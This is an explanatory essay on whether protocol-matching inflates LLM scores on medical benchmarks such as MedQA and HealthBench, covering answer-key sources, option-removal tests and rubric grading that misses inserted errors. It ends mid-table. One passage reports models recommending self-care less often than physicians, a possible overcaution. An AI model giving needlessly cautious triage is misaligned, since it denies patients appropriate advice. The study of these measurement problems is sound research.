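# Does following written protocols make AI look more competent than it is in professional work?

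## Why some professions run on written protocols, and how that could inflate an AI's score

Doctors, insurance adjusters and bank compliance officers do much of their work under written protocols, meaning rules or guidelines that set out what a professional should do in a defined situation. A clinical guideline recommends treatment for a stage of heart failure. An insurance policy specifies which fire damage the insurer will pay for, and a regulator's manual lists what a bank has to report. Developers now offer AI for all of this work, mostly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in text. On many tests, these models score at least as well as qualified professionals.

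If test makers take the right answers from the same rules that the models read in training, a high score may show only protocol-matching, which means giving the answer that the written protocol prescribes, whether or not it suits the case. People also pay experts to judge which rule applies, whether the facts suffice, and when to depart from the rule.

### How the rules took over

For most of the twentieth century, American doctors made decisions largely from experience and from what leading colleagues taught them. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) traces the loss of confidence in this approach to studies from the 1970s onwards. In 1973 John Wennberg documented wide differences in practice between local communities whose patients seemed much alike. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, later judged that 17% of coronary angiographies,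 32% of operations to clear the neck arteries and 17% of upper gastrointestinal endoscopies were inappropriate. Another team found inadequate or undocumented reasons for 77 of 382 pacemaker implants. Meanwhile, the medical literature had grown so large that an internist would have had to read 33 articles every day of the year to keep up.

Guidelines offered a way to summarise the evidence and limit the variation. In 1989 Congress called for an agency to develop them. The agency produced about twenty before back surgeons, who disliked its advice on lower back pain, helped to end its role as an author in 1995. Other bodies continued to write guidelines, and by 2011 an international database listed more than 3,700 from 39 countries. In *The Emergence of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Weisz, Cambrosio and colleagues (2007) argue that many groups together built a new kind of regulation, whereas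 historians usually explain the growth by administrators' wish to cut costs or the profession's wish to protect its autonomy. Regulators had long standardised credentials, which vouch for a person's training, and since the 1960s they have increasingly standardised procedures too. Written procedures are convenient for testing a machine because they let anyone check an answer, whoever or whatever produced it.

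Insurers adopted written rules for a different reason, which is that they sell written promises. *Policy Form Standardization* describes standard policies as a long-established practice that is generally immune from federal antitrust scrutiny. Statutes set some of the wording. PropertyCasualty360's *Standard Fire Insurance Policy* (2012) notes that they carried the provisions of the 1943 New York fire policy into modern property forms. Insurers also have good reason to keep phrases that judges have already interpreted, because courts read an ambiguous policy against the insurer that drafted it. Schwarcz (2021), in *The Role of Courts in the Evolution of Standard Form Contracts*, calls this doctrine central to insurance law. However, Schwarcz, in *Reevaluating Standardized Insurance Policies*, found that homeowners' policies differ radically between carriers on important provisions, and mostly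 cover less than the presumed industry standard. An adjuster who answers from the standard form without opening the customer's own policy will therefore get some claims wrong.

In bank compliance, professionals have sometimes made the rules stricter than regulators intended. US banks file suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. Regulators had once suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity about every 90 days. In answers published in October 2025, the Federal Reserve and other agencies acknowledged that this suggestion had come to be seen as requiring a separate review of the customer after each report. NCUA (2025), the federal credit union regulator's version of those answers, also states that no rule requires an institution to document a decision *not* to report. According to the payments news outlet PYMNTS, the law firm WilmerHale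 called the old habit a culture of "defensive documentation". FinCEN's *Key Changes Program NPRM* (2026) summarises a proposed rule that is meant to move banks' anti-money-laundering programmes away from a purely "check-the-box" exercise and give banks more discretion to concentrate on their higher risks.

### Blame, and what it does to practice

Fear of blame plausibly explains much of this reliance on written protocols, and in medicine that includes the fear of being sued. A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct a court expects of a competent professional. Many courts still judge this mainly by what other doctors do, as Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) note in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "restatements" of the law courts may adopt, has now revised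 the test. According to the same article, the new version defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge regarded as competent among similar clinicians in comparable circumstances. Under this version, juries may sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards, and evidence-based guidelines are formally recognised.

That welcome favours doctors over patients. Under section 6(b) of the new text, a doctor accused of negligence may cite compliance with a relevant and authoritative guideline in defence, and that compliance may be enough to show acceptable care. The patient cannot use a departure from the guideline in the same way. Stewart and Peck, who both took part in the project and oppose this rule, argue in *A Bridge Too Far* (2025) that it protects defendants without giving plaintiffs an equivalent benefit. They also object that no court has ever held that guidelines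 constitute the standard of care, that many guidelines contradict one another, and that some are attempts to favour defendants in litigation. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), a paper on how researchers train and test medical AI, argues that because following a guideline can excuse a doctor, while departing from one does not in itself prove fault, an answer grounded in guidelines may be "merely defensible rather than accurate".

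Defensive practice, which medical writers call defensive medicine, means acting more to avoid blame or liability than to benefit the patient or client. It is hard to measure how much fear of lawsuits changes what doctors do, because few places have similar patients who differ in whether they can sue. The US Military Health System is one of them. Active-duty patients cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Their dependents and military retirees can, and so can every patient who goes to a civilian hospital under contract.

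Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used those rules to make two comparisons. First, they compared active-duty inpatients treated on and off base, using patients who could sue in either setting to adjust for ordinary differences between the two. Second, they followed what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to civilian ones, where they could sue. The data covered nearly 12 million beneficiaries between 2003 and 2013, according to NBER's summary of the working paper, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). In both comparisons, patients who could not sue received about 5% less care. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower. The researchers found no sign in deaths or readmissions that these patients fared worse, but they did not consider that settled, and in the published version they call the evidence on spending "suggestive". Military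 doctors are more often on salary than other doctors, and active-duty patients are healthier than the public, so the results may not apply to an ordinary hospital.

Five percent is a modest share of care, and the estimate is better supported than most in this field. According to *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*, most studies have used state tort reform as a proxy for liability and have reached inconsistent results. The 22% figure matters more for designing AI tests because it suggests that liability affects the diagnostic work-up most.

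Surveys make defensive medicine look much more extensive. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a national survey of US neurosurgeons, 72% of respondents reported ordering imaging solely for defensive reasons, 67% laboratory tests and 66% consultations. These figures show how many doctors do this at all, but little about how often. The paper also describes how defensive habits become standard practice over time. For example, doctors once used a thorough history and examination to decide whether a patient with back pain needed a scan, but the scan is now becoming part of the initial work-up. A panel that bases a guideline or test on standard practice may then include the defensive habit without noticing.

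LLMs may already show a trace of this. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared the triage advice of physicians and several older models, including GPT-4o. Most of the models roughly matched the clinicians on baseline cases, but several recommended self-care substantially less often. They could have absorbed defensive practice from medical text, but the caution could equally have been added deliberately by developers. The models also differed considerably from one another.

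### What a test of competence measures

Every test has an answer key, which is whatever the testers count as correct, such as a guideline, a panel's opinion, a confirmed diagnosis or a later outcome. A process measure covers what the professional did, such as whether the recorded treatment plan was appropriate, while an outcome measure covers what happened afterwards, such as whether the patient recovered. Either can improve without the other. Early detection, for example, is a good process only if it leads to something that helps the patient. Kaul and Khurshid point to screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer, which randomised trials showed to be less worthwhile than doctors had expected.

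Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that the usual medical benchmarks have much construct validity. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* she argues that exam questions have raised expectations they cannot support, and that even doctors' multiple-choice results do not indicate their actual performance. The article also cites a review that found only 5% of studies of healthcare LLMs had used real patient data.

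A poor answer key can spoil a test that looks rigorous. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a multiple-choice question from a published case of a 28-year-old woman with recurrent pancreatitis and a variant in the gene linked to cystic fibrosis. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, outside its approved uses, and the pancreatitis resolved, so the right answer is that the drug is effective, with low certainty. They ran the question through two automated checks that other researchers had used to build a benchmark, in which Google's model Gemini compares a proposed answer with the drug's official US label. The answer "ineffective" passed both. When they attached the case report, Gemini chose the right answer, and it still rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. Gemini's reasoning was sound, but the label was the wrong source for judging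 this answer, because a drug label sets legal limits on how the manufacturer markets the drug and does not discuss off-label use. The original benchmark also had pharmacists verify its questions, which this demonstration did not test, and a single case cannot show how common such errors are.

### The inflation argument

Together, these points form an argument that AI scores in rule-bound professions are too high. Some of its three premises have stronger evidence than others.

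The argument that protocols inflate an AI's score starts from the claim that evaluators grade answers against written rules. Kaul and Khurshid found 4,609 clinical evaluations of LLMs, of which 789 nominally concerned treatment. In 702 of those 789 (89%), the testers relied on guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable treatment benchmarks with real patient outcomes. The 89% includes expert opinion as well as written rules, so the share that rests on rules alone must be smaller. However, experts may themselves rely on guidelines when they grade answers. The same analysis found that most of the clinical criteria in one checklist benchmark were based on guidelines.

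Rules are also abundant in training text. Most of the medical language models that Kaul and Khurshid tabulated were trained on guidelines and medical publications, either included explicitly or gathered through large web crawls. Only some small models, trained on sequences of events in health records rather than on language, had learned from treatments paired with patient outcomes. A doctor in residency, by contrast, spends years watching what treatments do.

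The remaining premise is that tests under-sample off-protocol cases, those that no written rule covers or in which following the rule would be a mistake. This premise is supported more by reasoning than by counts. Test writers need questions with answers that their colleagues will accept. When no rule settles a question, experts disagree, so test writers tend to drop it or never include it. Kaul and Khurshid remark in passing that one benchmark's check for clarity arguably favours simplistic questions.

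They also describe the kind of case that gets left out. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen legs, a side effect of her drug diltiazem. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, and the furosemide worsened her potassium deficiency. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and cut the number of pills, which she had trouble taking as prescribed. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from guidelines and other authoritative texts, proposed more furosemide and additional drugs. Two versions of ChatGPT for health professionals also missed the chain of side effects. Guidelines seldom cover such chains, because resolving them requires undoing an earlier decision.

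If all this holds, a test score mostly reflects performance on protocol cases, and anyone who reads it as competence in the whole job assumes that the model does about as well on the rest. For human candidates the assumption has some backing, because a US doctor must also complete a residency before board certification. An LLM that passes the exam has passed the exam. Whether skill on protocol cases carries over to the others is the real crux, and it is an empirical question. The argument yields four predictions:

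1. Answer keys trace to guidelines. Anyone who follows a benchmark's correct answers back to their origin should mostly arrive at a written rule, or at experts repeating one.
2. Models do worse where no rule decides.
3. Process gains fail to become outcome gains: AI improves the recorded quality of the work more than it improves what happens to patients or clients.
4. The lead over humans shrinks off-protocol.

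The fourth is a better test than the second, because off-protocol cases are hard for everybody and a falling score on them may reflect only that difficulty. The third also needs care, since a trial can show no change in outcomes if it was too small to detect one, whatever the AI contributed.

### The case for following the rules

Many clinicians would answer that this argument undervalues rules. Medicine adopted guidelines because unaided judgment had done badly, as the RAND figures showed. A good guideline pools more trials and experience than any individual could gather. Doctors also struggle to learn which treatments work from their own practice because, as Kaul and Khurshid themselves point out, they never see how the same patient would have done on the other drug. *Role of practice standardization in outcome optimization for CDH*, a review about a birth defect of the diaphragm, says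 standardised care is measurable and reproducible and helps clinicians make complex decisions. Yet large studies found that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time, partly because of outdated training or lack of knowledge. On this view, matching good rules is most of competence, and a model that does so reliably provides something many patients now lack. In some settings, simple rules have even outperformed experts. But low adherence could also reflect doctors tailoring care to their patients. Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that physicians may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which could mean either that they tailor care more when they care most about the patient or that affection leads them to give worse care.

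### A worked example

How much the disagreement matters depends on how often exceptions turn up. Take an invented example, with numbers chosen for illustration only. A model answers 98% of protocol cases correctly and 50% of exceptions. A professional manages 90% and 80%. The overall scores then depend on the mix:

| Share of exceptions | Model | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0 | 90.0 |
| 5% | 95.6 | 89.5 |
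| 25% | 86.0 | 87.5 |

If a share *e* of cases are exceptions, the model scores 98 − 48*e* and the professional scores 90 − 10*e*. The scores are equal when *e* is about 21%, and the model leads below that. On a test with 5% exceptions, the model would lead by about six points, but a clinic or claims department where a quarter of cases are exceptions would still do better with the professional.

Counting all mistakes equally also favours the model. In 1,000 cases, 50 of them exceptions, the model makes 44 mistakes, 25 of them on exceptions, and the professional makes 105, 10 of them on exceptions. If a mistake on an exception does more than about five times the harm of an ordinary one, the professional does less harm overall, even when only 5% of cases are exceptions.

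A faulty answer key distorts the comparison further. Suppose the testers mark the rule as correct in every case, including the exceptions, and that every mistake on an exception comes from following the rule. With 25% exceptions, the model still scores 86.0 because it followed the rule in half of them and departed from it in the other half. The professional correctly departed from the rule in 80% of the exceptions, so their score drops from 87.5 to 72.5. The model appears to lead by 13.5 points when it is actually 1.5 points behind.

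## Medical licensing questions, and what happens when the answer options change

The best-known evidence that LLMs know medicine comes from MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph, asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and lists four or five answers, one of which is correct.

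### How examiners write a question they can defend

Examiners call this format "single best answer", and the other answers need not be false. The question-writing guidelines from NBME (2003), the board that writes the US exam, include an example in which the correct diagnosis is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the four other options, including polio, are also somewhat likely. The question is fair because the five diagnoses can be ranked by likelihood, and experts would all rank Guillain-Barré first. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) recommends writing one correct answer and several plausible but clearly incorrect ones.

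Examiners need that agreement because a candidate who fails may dispute the marking. The format therefore favours questions about settled practice, where experts and written guidelines usually agree.

Under a later NBME guide, hosted online by the neurological subspecialty certifier UCNS, questions should test the application of knowledge rather than the recall of isolated facts. Candidates must also be able to answer from the patient description and the question alone. This means the writer has already picked out the relevant findings and made sure they are sufficient, a judgment that doctors have to make themselves in a clinic.

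### From a failing score to the ceiling

In 2022 the best model trained specially for medical licensing questions scored 50.3% on MedQA, where a human needs about 60% to pass. Codex, an OpenAI model built for programming, reached 60.2% that year. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, examined several models of that generation, including GPT-3.5, and tried prompts that made them reason step by step. By 2023 GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2 had scored about 86%, just under the 87% that researchers use as the expert level. OpenAI's o1-preview then reached 96%, and *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* gives 95.6% for GPT-5.

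Scores have hardly moved since. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on all 1,273 MedQA test questions in September 2026, and the two best, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, tied at 94.7%. The test did not include the year's strongest models, but they could score only about five points higher. Scores on other licensing exams are similar. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national exam.

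Because MedQA is public, models may have seen the questions in training. To check for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models only the answer options from MedQA and two similar question sets, and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models could do so for about a quarter of the questions. On average, models answered 88.4% correctly when they could reconstruct the question and 81.0% when they could not. Familiarity therefore seems to raise the score only a little. Even the seven-point gap may partly reflect that easy questions are also easier to reconstruct.

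### Replacing the right answer

A model that had never seen a particular question could still answer it correctly by recognising which option usually goes with the description. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for this by replacing the correct option in each of 100 sampled MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In March and April 2025 the researchers gave six models both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

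| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 of 68 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (95.6%) | 54 of 68 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 (88.2%) | 42 of 68 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 40 of 68 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 (85.3%) | 33 of 68 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 29 of 68 (42.6%) | 38.2 |

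The losses are net figures. DeepSeek-R1, for example, missed five of the original questions and 11 of the altered ones, a net loss of six. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost the least. They were the only reasoning models tested, meaning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

The test had only 68 questions, so the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain. The published report's text also attributes three of the losses to the wrong models, so the figures above come from its table. Its confidence intervals move in steps of 1/74 instead of 1/68, which suggests that the researchers calculated them on a slightly different set of questions. Neither reporting error undermines the main result, since four of the six models lost more than a quarter of the available marks.

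Bedi and colleagues argue that the patient and the medicine are the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. They take the drop as a sign of pattern-matching, and warn that such models may fail when a patient does not fit a familiar pattern.

### Would doctors lose marks too?

No doctors took the altered test, so the experiment cannot show whether the loss is unique to machines. People would probably lose marks too. Boston University advises teachers not to use "none of the above". According to Washington University's *Writing Assessment Questions*, the option turns a best-answer question into a true-or-false one, because the candidate must weigh each listed answer against every answer the writer left out.

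In the NBME example, if Guillain-Barré is removed from the list, a candidate who reads "most likely" as "most likely of these" will choose the runner-up, which was never totally wrong. The clinician's check should have removed questions where the runner-up was defensible, which may be why some of the 32 rejected questions failed. But the candidate's task is still harder than before, because they now have to reject every option outright instead of just finding the best one.

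Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) later made the same kind of replacement in *CLEAR*, testing 17 models, of which GPT-5.2 was the most advanced. On MedQA questions with four wrong options, GPT-5.2 fell from 90.5% to 65.0% and GPT-4o from 85.5% to 51.0%. Guo and colleagues do not say whether a clinician checked the altered questions, so "none of the above" may not always have been the right answer. However, GPT-4o lost 34.5 points here and 36.8 on Bedi and colleagues' questions, which a clinician had checked, so faulty questions are probably not the main cause.

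Guo and colleagues also varied the number of wrong options. With one wrong option beside "None of the Above", GPT-5.2 correctly rejected it 92% of the time. If each wrong option had an independent 8% chance of misleading the model, it would reject all four about 72% of the time (0.92⁴ ≈ 0.716). The measured figure with four was 65%, so independent chances account for about three-quarters of the fall. A doctor who was equally reliable on each option would lose nearly as much. The assumption of independence is crude, but the calculation shows that a large drop can occur without any special weakness in the model's reasoning.

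The wording of the option mattered as well. On difficult published cases with the right answer removed, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. On the same cases, it chose the option 25% of the time when it was worded "I don't know" and 20% when it was worded "I need assistance". Guo and colleagues conclude that pattern-matching cannot be the whole explanation and that models are also biased against declining to answer, perhaps because developers train them on human ratings that favour helpful-looking answers. The weakness matters in practice because a doctor's first list of possible diagnoses sometimes leaves out the right one.

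It is less clear how much the newest models share this weakness. GPT-5.2 had to answer without writing out any reasoning in these comparisons, and neither group tested the leading reasoning models of late 2026. The two reasoning models tested in 2025 lost the least accuracy, so current ones may lose even less.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models from 2026 on a related change, removing the options altogether. Across 2,576 questions from MedQA and the two similar sets, the average score of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. They conclude that much of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options. But some questions make little sense without them, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a molar tooth. Another LLM also graded the answers against the original key, so it could mark a different but reasonable next step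 as wrong. Benchmarks designed for free text, such as HealthBench, partly avoid this grading problem by using physicians' checklists. The 31-point fall therefore reflects both a real dependence on the options and the problems caused by using questions in a form their writers never intended.

### Answering without the picture

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) tested models on questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case with an image that a candidate is meant to need, such as a scan or a photograph of the skin. When the images were removed, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. Many of the questions were evidently answerable from the text alone, so the result reflects the benchmarks as much as the models.

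The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Guessing would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. When the team shuffled the options, its score without images fell to 32.0%. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, it fell to exactly 20%. GPT-5 had apparently been using the familiar group of options as a clue, through memory of the published question or through knowledge of which diagnoses tend to appear together.

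When the images were included, shuffling raised GPT-5's score slightly and irrelevant wrong options raised it to 90.9%, so the model was using them. But when the researchers substituted an image that made one of the wrong options correct, for 40 questions, its score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that the new images may simply have been harder to read.

GPT-4o got only 3.4% of the 175 questions right without images because it frequently refused to answer. A doctor asked to diagnose a rash from a missing photograph should also refuse. The scoring gave no credit for refusals, so the models that guessed scored more than 30 points higher than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o behaved most like a careful professional.

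Few medical benchmarks would reveal such behaviour. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, assessed 56 of them against MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria. An LLM proposed the scores, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics reviewed and corrected them. Of the 56 benchmarks, 50 (89%) did not test whether small changes to the input alter the answer, and 51 (91%) did not evaluate how a model handles uncertainty, which is the subject of script concordance tests. In 49 (88%), the developers had done nothing about the risk that models had already seen the questions. Only 21 used highly realistic clinical scenarios.

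MedCheck also gives credit to benchmarks that rely on recognised sources such as clinical guidelines, which is a sensible guard against invented answers. But it also lets a benchmark improve its rating by taking its answer key from the written rules, and MedCheck has no criterion for whether the key includes cases where a good doctor would depart from those rules.

### Exam scores and patient deaths

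The strongest argument for exam questions is that, in studies of human doctors, scores predict patient outcomes. A 2014 study by Norcini and colleagues covered about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania under doctors who had trained abroad. Each extra point on the clinical knowledge part of the US licensing exam was associated with 0.2% lower mortality, or about 4% per standard deviation (roughly 20 points).

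In 2024, Gray and colleagues found a similar pattern among newly trained hospital doctors and their Medicare patients, using scores from the certification exam in internal medicine. Patients of doctors in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, and about 9% less likely to return to hospital in that time. Both differences are relative. About 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so 8% amounts to roughly three deaths per thousand patients. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of residency did not predict mortality.

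That last finding counts against the idea that exams are a poor substitute for judgment, because the multiple-choice exam predicted deaths better than supervisors who had watched these doctors at work. It supports the view that knowing settled practice is a large part of competence. But both studies are observational, so they cannot establish that the knowledge itself saved the patients. High scorers may also be more diligent or find jobs in better hospitals, although researchers try to adjust for such differences.

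The cause of the correlation between exam scores and performance hardly matters for predicting how a doctor will do. A high score is informative partly because doctors who have exam knowledge usually have other abilities too. Those who learned more from books had probably also learned more from patients during their training. An LLM can score 95% without ever having taken a history or noticed that a patient looks worse than yesterday. The correlation among doctors gives no information about how well a model does these things, because every doctor in the data had practised them.

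There is some evidence that models can be good at one clinical skill and poor at a related one. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 LLMs on 29 standardised cases. According to Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all of them named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they consistently did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses earlier on. That combination would be surprising in a doctor. However, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, medical students scored the answers against a standard reference work, the MSD Manual. A reasonable list that differed from the manual may therefore have lost marks.

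Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, came closer to testing the link directly. They collected 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies of clinical tasks and compared the results with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA predicted performance on the clinical tasks better than the other benchmarks they examined, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean that both measures always ranked the models in the same order. The correlation was strong for treatment, diagnosis and clinical knowledge but much weaker for communicating with patients and managing their care overall.

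Even 0.59 may be too high, because two-thirds of these "clinical" evaluations were multiple-choice tests and some used board exam questions. It could also be too low, because the typical task compared only three or four models, and noise in such small comparisons can hide a real relationship. MedQA is therefore some guide to which model will do better on other written medical tasks. None of the 702 evaluations measured what happened to a patient, so there is still no AI equivalent of the findings on doctors' exam scores and patient deaths.

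## HealthBench: chat answers graded against physicians' checklists

In OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, a model reads a conversation about someone's health and writes the next reply. Another model grades the reply against a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. The model being tested can't pick up clues from answer options, as it could on a multiple-choice test, but a high score is still only as meaningful as the checklists.

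According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on HealthBench, producing 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria. In 2026 Hicks and colleagues at OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers work that clinicians might hand to an AI. Its 525 tasks come from real queries by 190 physicians. They include advising on a patient's care, helping with notes and other documents, and summarizing the evidence on a clinical question.

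### How an answer earns and loses points

Each criterion on HealthBench is worth between −10 and +10 points. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) mentions criteria covering facts the answer should include and technical jargon it should avoid. The grading model decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

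In an invented example, a parent asks about a fever in a six-week-old baby. The checklist gives 10 points for advising an immediate medical assessment, 4 for explaining how to take the temperature and 3 for plain language. It deducts 9 for suggesting that the parent wait a day. An answer that advises an immediate assessment in plain language earns 13 of 17 points, or 76%. If the same answer also says that waiting until tomorrow would be fine, its score drops to 4 of 17, or 24%. The deduction applies only because the physician who wrote the checklist expected that mistake.

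GPT-4.1 grades the original HealthBench and GPT-5.4 grades the Professional version. Longer answers tend to score higher on both because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI estimated this effect by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity, and now adjusts for it. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives a deduction of 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, with a matching bonus for shorter answers. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.6 before adjustment, with answers averaging 2,894 characters. The extra 894 characters lower the score by 894 ÷ 500 × 1.47 ≈ 2.6 points, to 54.0.

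### Doctors' scores on doctors' checklists

OpenAI also had physicians answer the HealthBench Professional tasks with no time limit and full web access. They scored 43.7, according to TokenFeed's *AI beats doctors at their own jobs*, while ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of GPT-5.4 for health professionals, scored 59.0.

Models have improved since then. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, lists length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. (This GPT-5.6 Sol is a slightly different version from the one in ChatGPT that scored 54.0.) OpenAI tested the Claude models itself. All four models scored at least eight points higher than the physicians.

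Surprisingly, physicians earned less than half the points on checklists that other physicians had written. They may have missed something important. But HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per task, so a doctor who leaves out one expected item can lose half the marks, even if the item seemed too obvious to write down for a colleague. Physicians may also disagree about what a good answer has to contain. The 15-point gap shows that the model included more of what the checklist writers wanted, which is a useful ability. It doesn't show how the model and physicians would compare in person, where a doctor can ask questions and examine the patient.

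### How many criteria have a guideline behind them

If the inflation argument is right, answer keys should trace back to guidelines. HealthBench Professional is a good place to check because physicians supplied their own criteria without a rulebook, so in theory the criteria should draw on experience as well as documents. Kaul and Khurshid suspected that experts facing an abstract grading task defer to the documents, so they classified all 1,135 criteria.

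They first used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to filter out criteria that were not about clinical facts or decisions, and hand-checked the 150 it removed. For each of the remaining 985, an automated workflow built on the same model then looked for a verbatim supporting passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document.

| Result of the search | Criteria | Share of the 985 |
|---|---|---|
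| A passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89% |
| The guideline does not cover the point | 67 | 7% |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | 3% |
| The guideline notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 1% |

After inspecting the results, Kaul and Khurshid assumed that at most 3% of the classifications were wrong and lowered their headline figure to 86%. They contrasted this with doctors' 55% to 60% adherence in everyday practice and concluded that what clinicians write for a benchmark may differ from what they do.

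The contrast is suggestive, but one figure measures the share of written criteria that have a supporting passage, and the other measures the share of care that matched a recommendation. A doctor can sincerely write that everyone with diabetes should have an annual eye examination and still forget to order it for some patients.

The 86% figure is good evidence for the first prediction, but it doesn't show that the physicians copied their criteria from guidelines. Good clinical advice and good guidelines should usually agree because they rest on the same research. There are also thousands of guidelines, so a thorough search will find support for most sensible statements. An emergency doctor who has never read a chest pain guideline would still write criteria that match one. The 28 contradictions suggest that some physicians relied on their own judgment, although a few may reflect an outdated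 guideline.

Guideline support doesn't prove that a criterion suits the patient in the conversation. The workflow checked for a supporting passage, but a patient can be an exception to an accurate passage. A physician would have to reread each case to judge whether the rule should apply.

A more decisive test would compare scores on the 881 supported criteria with scores on the other 104. If the models' lead over physicians came from matching protocols, it should shrink or vanish on the 104. Kaul and Khurshid published their classification of each criterion, so anyone with the graded answers could run this comparison. Until someone does, the classification shows where most of the criteria could have come from, but not how much that raises a model's score.

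Kaul and Khurshid's larger complaint is that HealthBench Professional contains no data on what happened to patients. A model would lose marks for correctly saying that a treatment works better than the guidelines suggest. They propose testing whether models can predict the results of completed randomised experiments or, where none exist, effects estimated from patient records. They concede that trials are an imperfect answer key, partly because trials measure average effects and often enrol unusual patients. Their proposal would also leave out much of what HealthBench covers, such as whether a worried parent can understand the answer.

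### Clinical errors that leave the score unchanged

Checklist grading can also inflate scores by missing mistakes, a problem that has little to do with guidelines. One HealthBench criterion requires that the answer contain no factually incorrect information. OpenAI had pairs of physicians and GPT-4.1 judge whether answers met this criterion in 5,105 cases, and Kaul and Khurshid tabulated the results. The two physicians disagreed in 1,258 cases, about a quarter. Both physicians found a factual error in 451 cases, and GPT-4.1 passed 246 of those answers. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, as OpenAI says, but that is a weak standard for this criterion.

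Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested the problem directly. They had another model insert a single clinical error into each of a set of answers from OpenAI's o3 model, leaving the rest unchanged. One answer about a child's ear infection originally recommended "pain/fever medicine (like acetaminophen or ibuprofen)". The altered version suggested aspirin, which can cause children to develop Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. Automated checks confirmed that each edit was small and contained the intended error. The researchers then graded both versions with the benchmark's checklist and grading model.

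Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

On HealthBench, the score was unchanged in 57.7% of 1,921 pairs, fell in 31.1% and rose in 11.2%. On HealthBench Professional, it was unchanged in 89.2% of 1,723 pairs and fell in only 7.0%. The table gives the rates by type of error, in percent.

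| Inserted error | Reviews finding it could change care | HealthBench score fell | HealthBench score unchanged | Professional score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (wrongly advising the patient to wait) | 100 | 72.8 | 23.6 | 85.8 |
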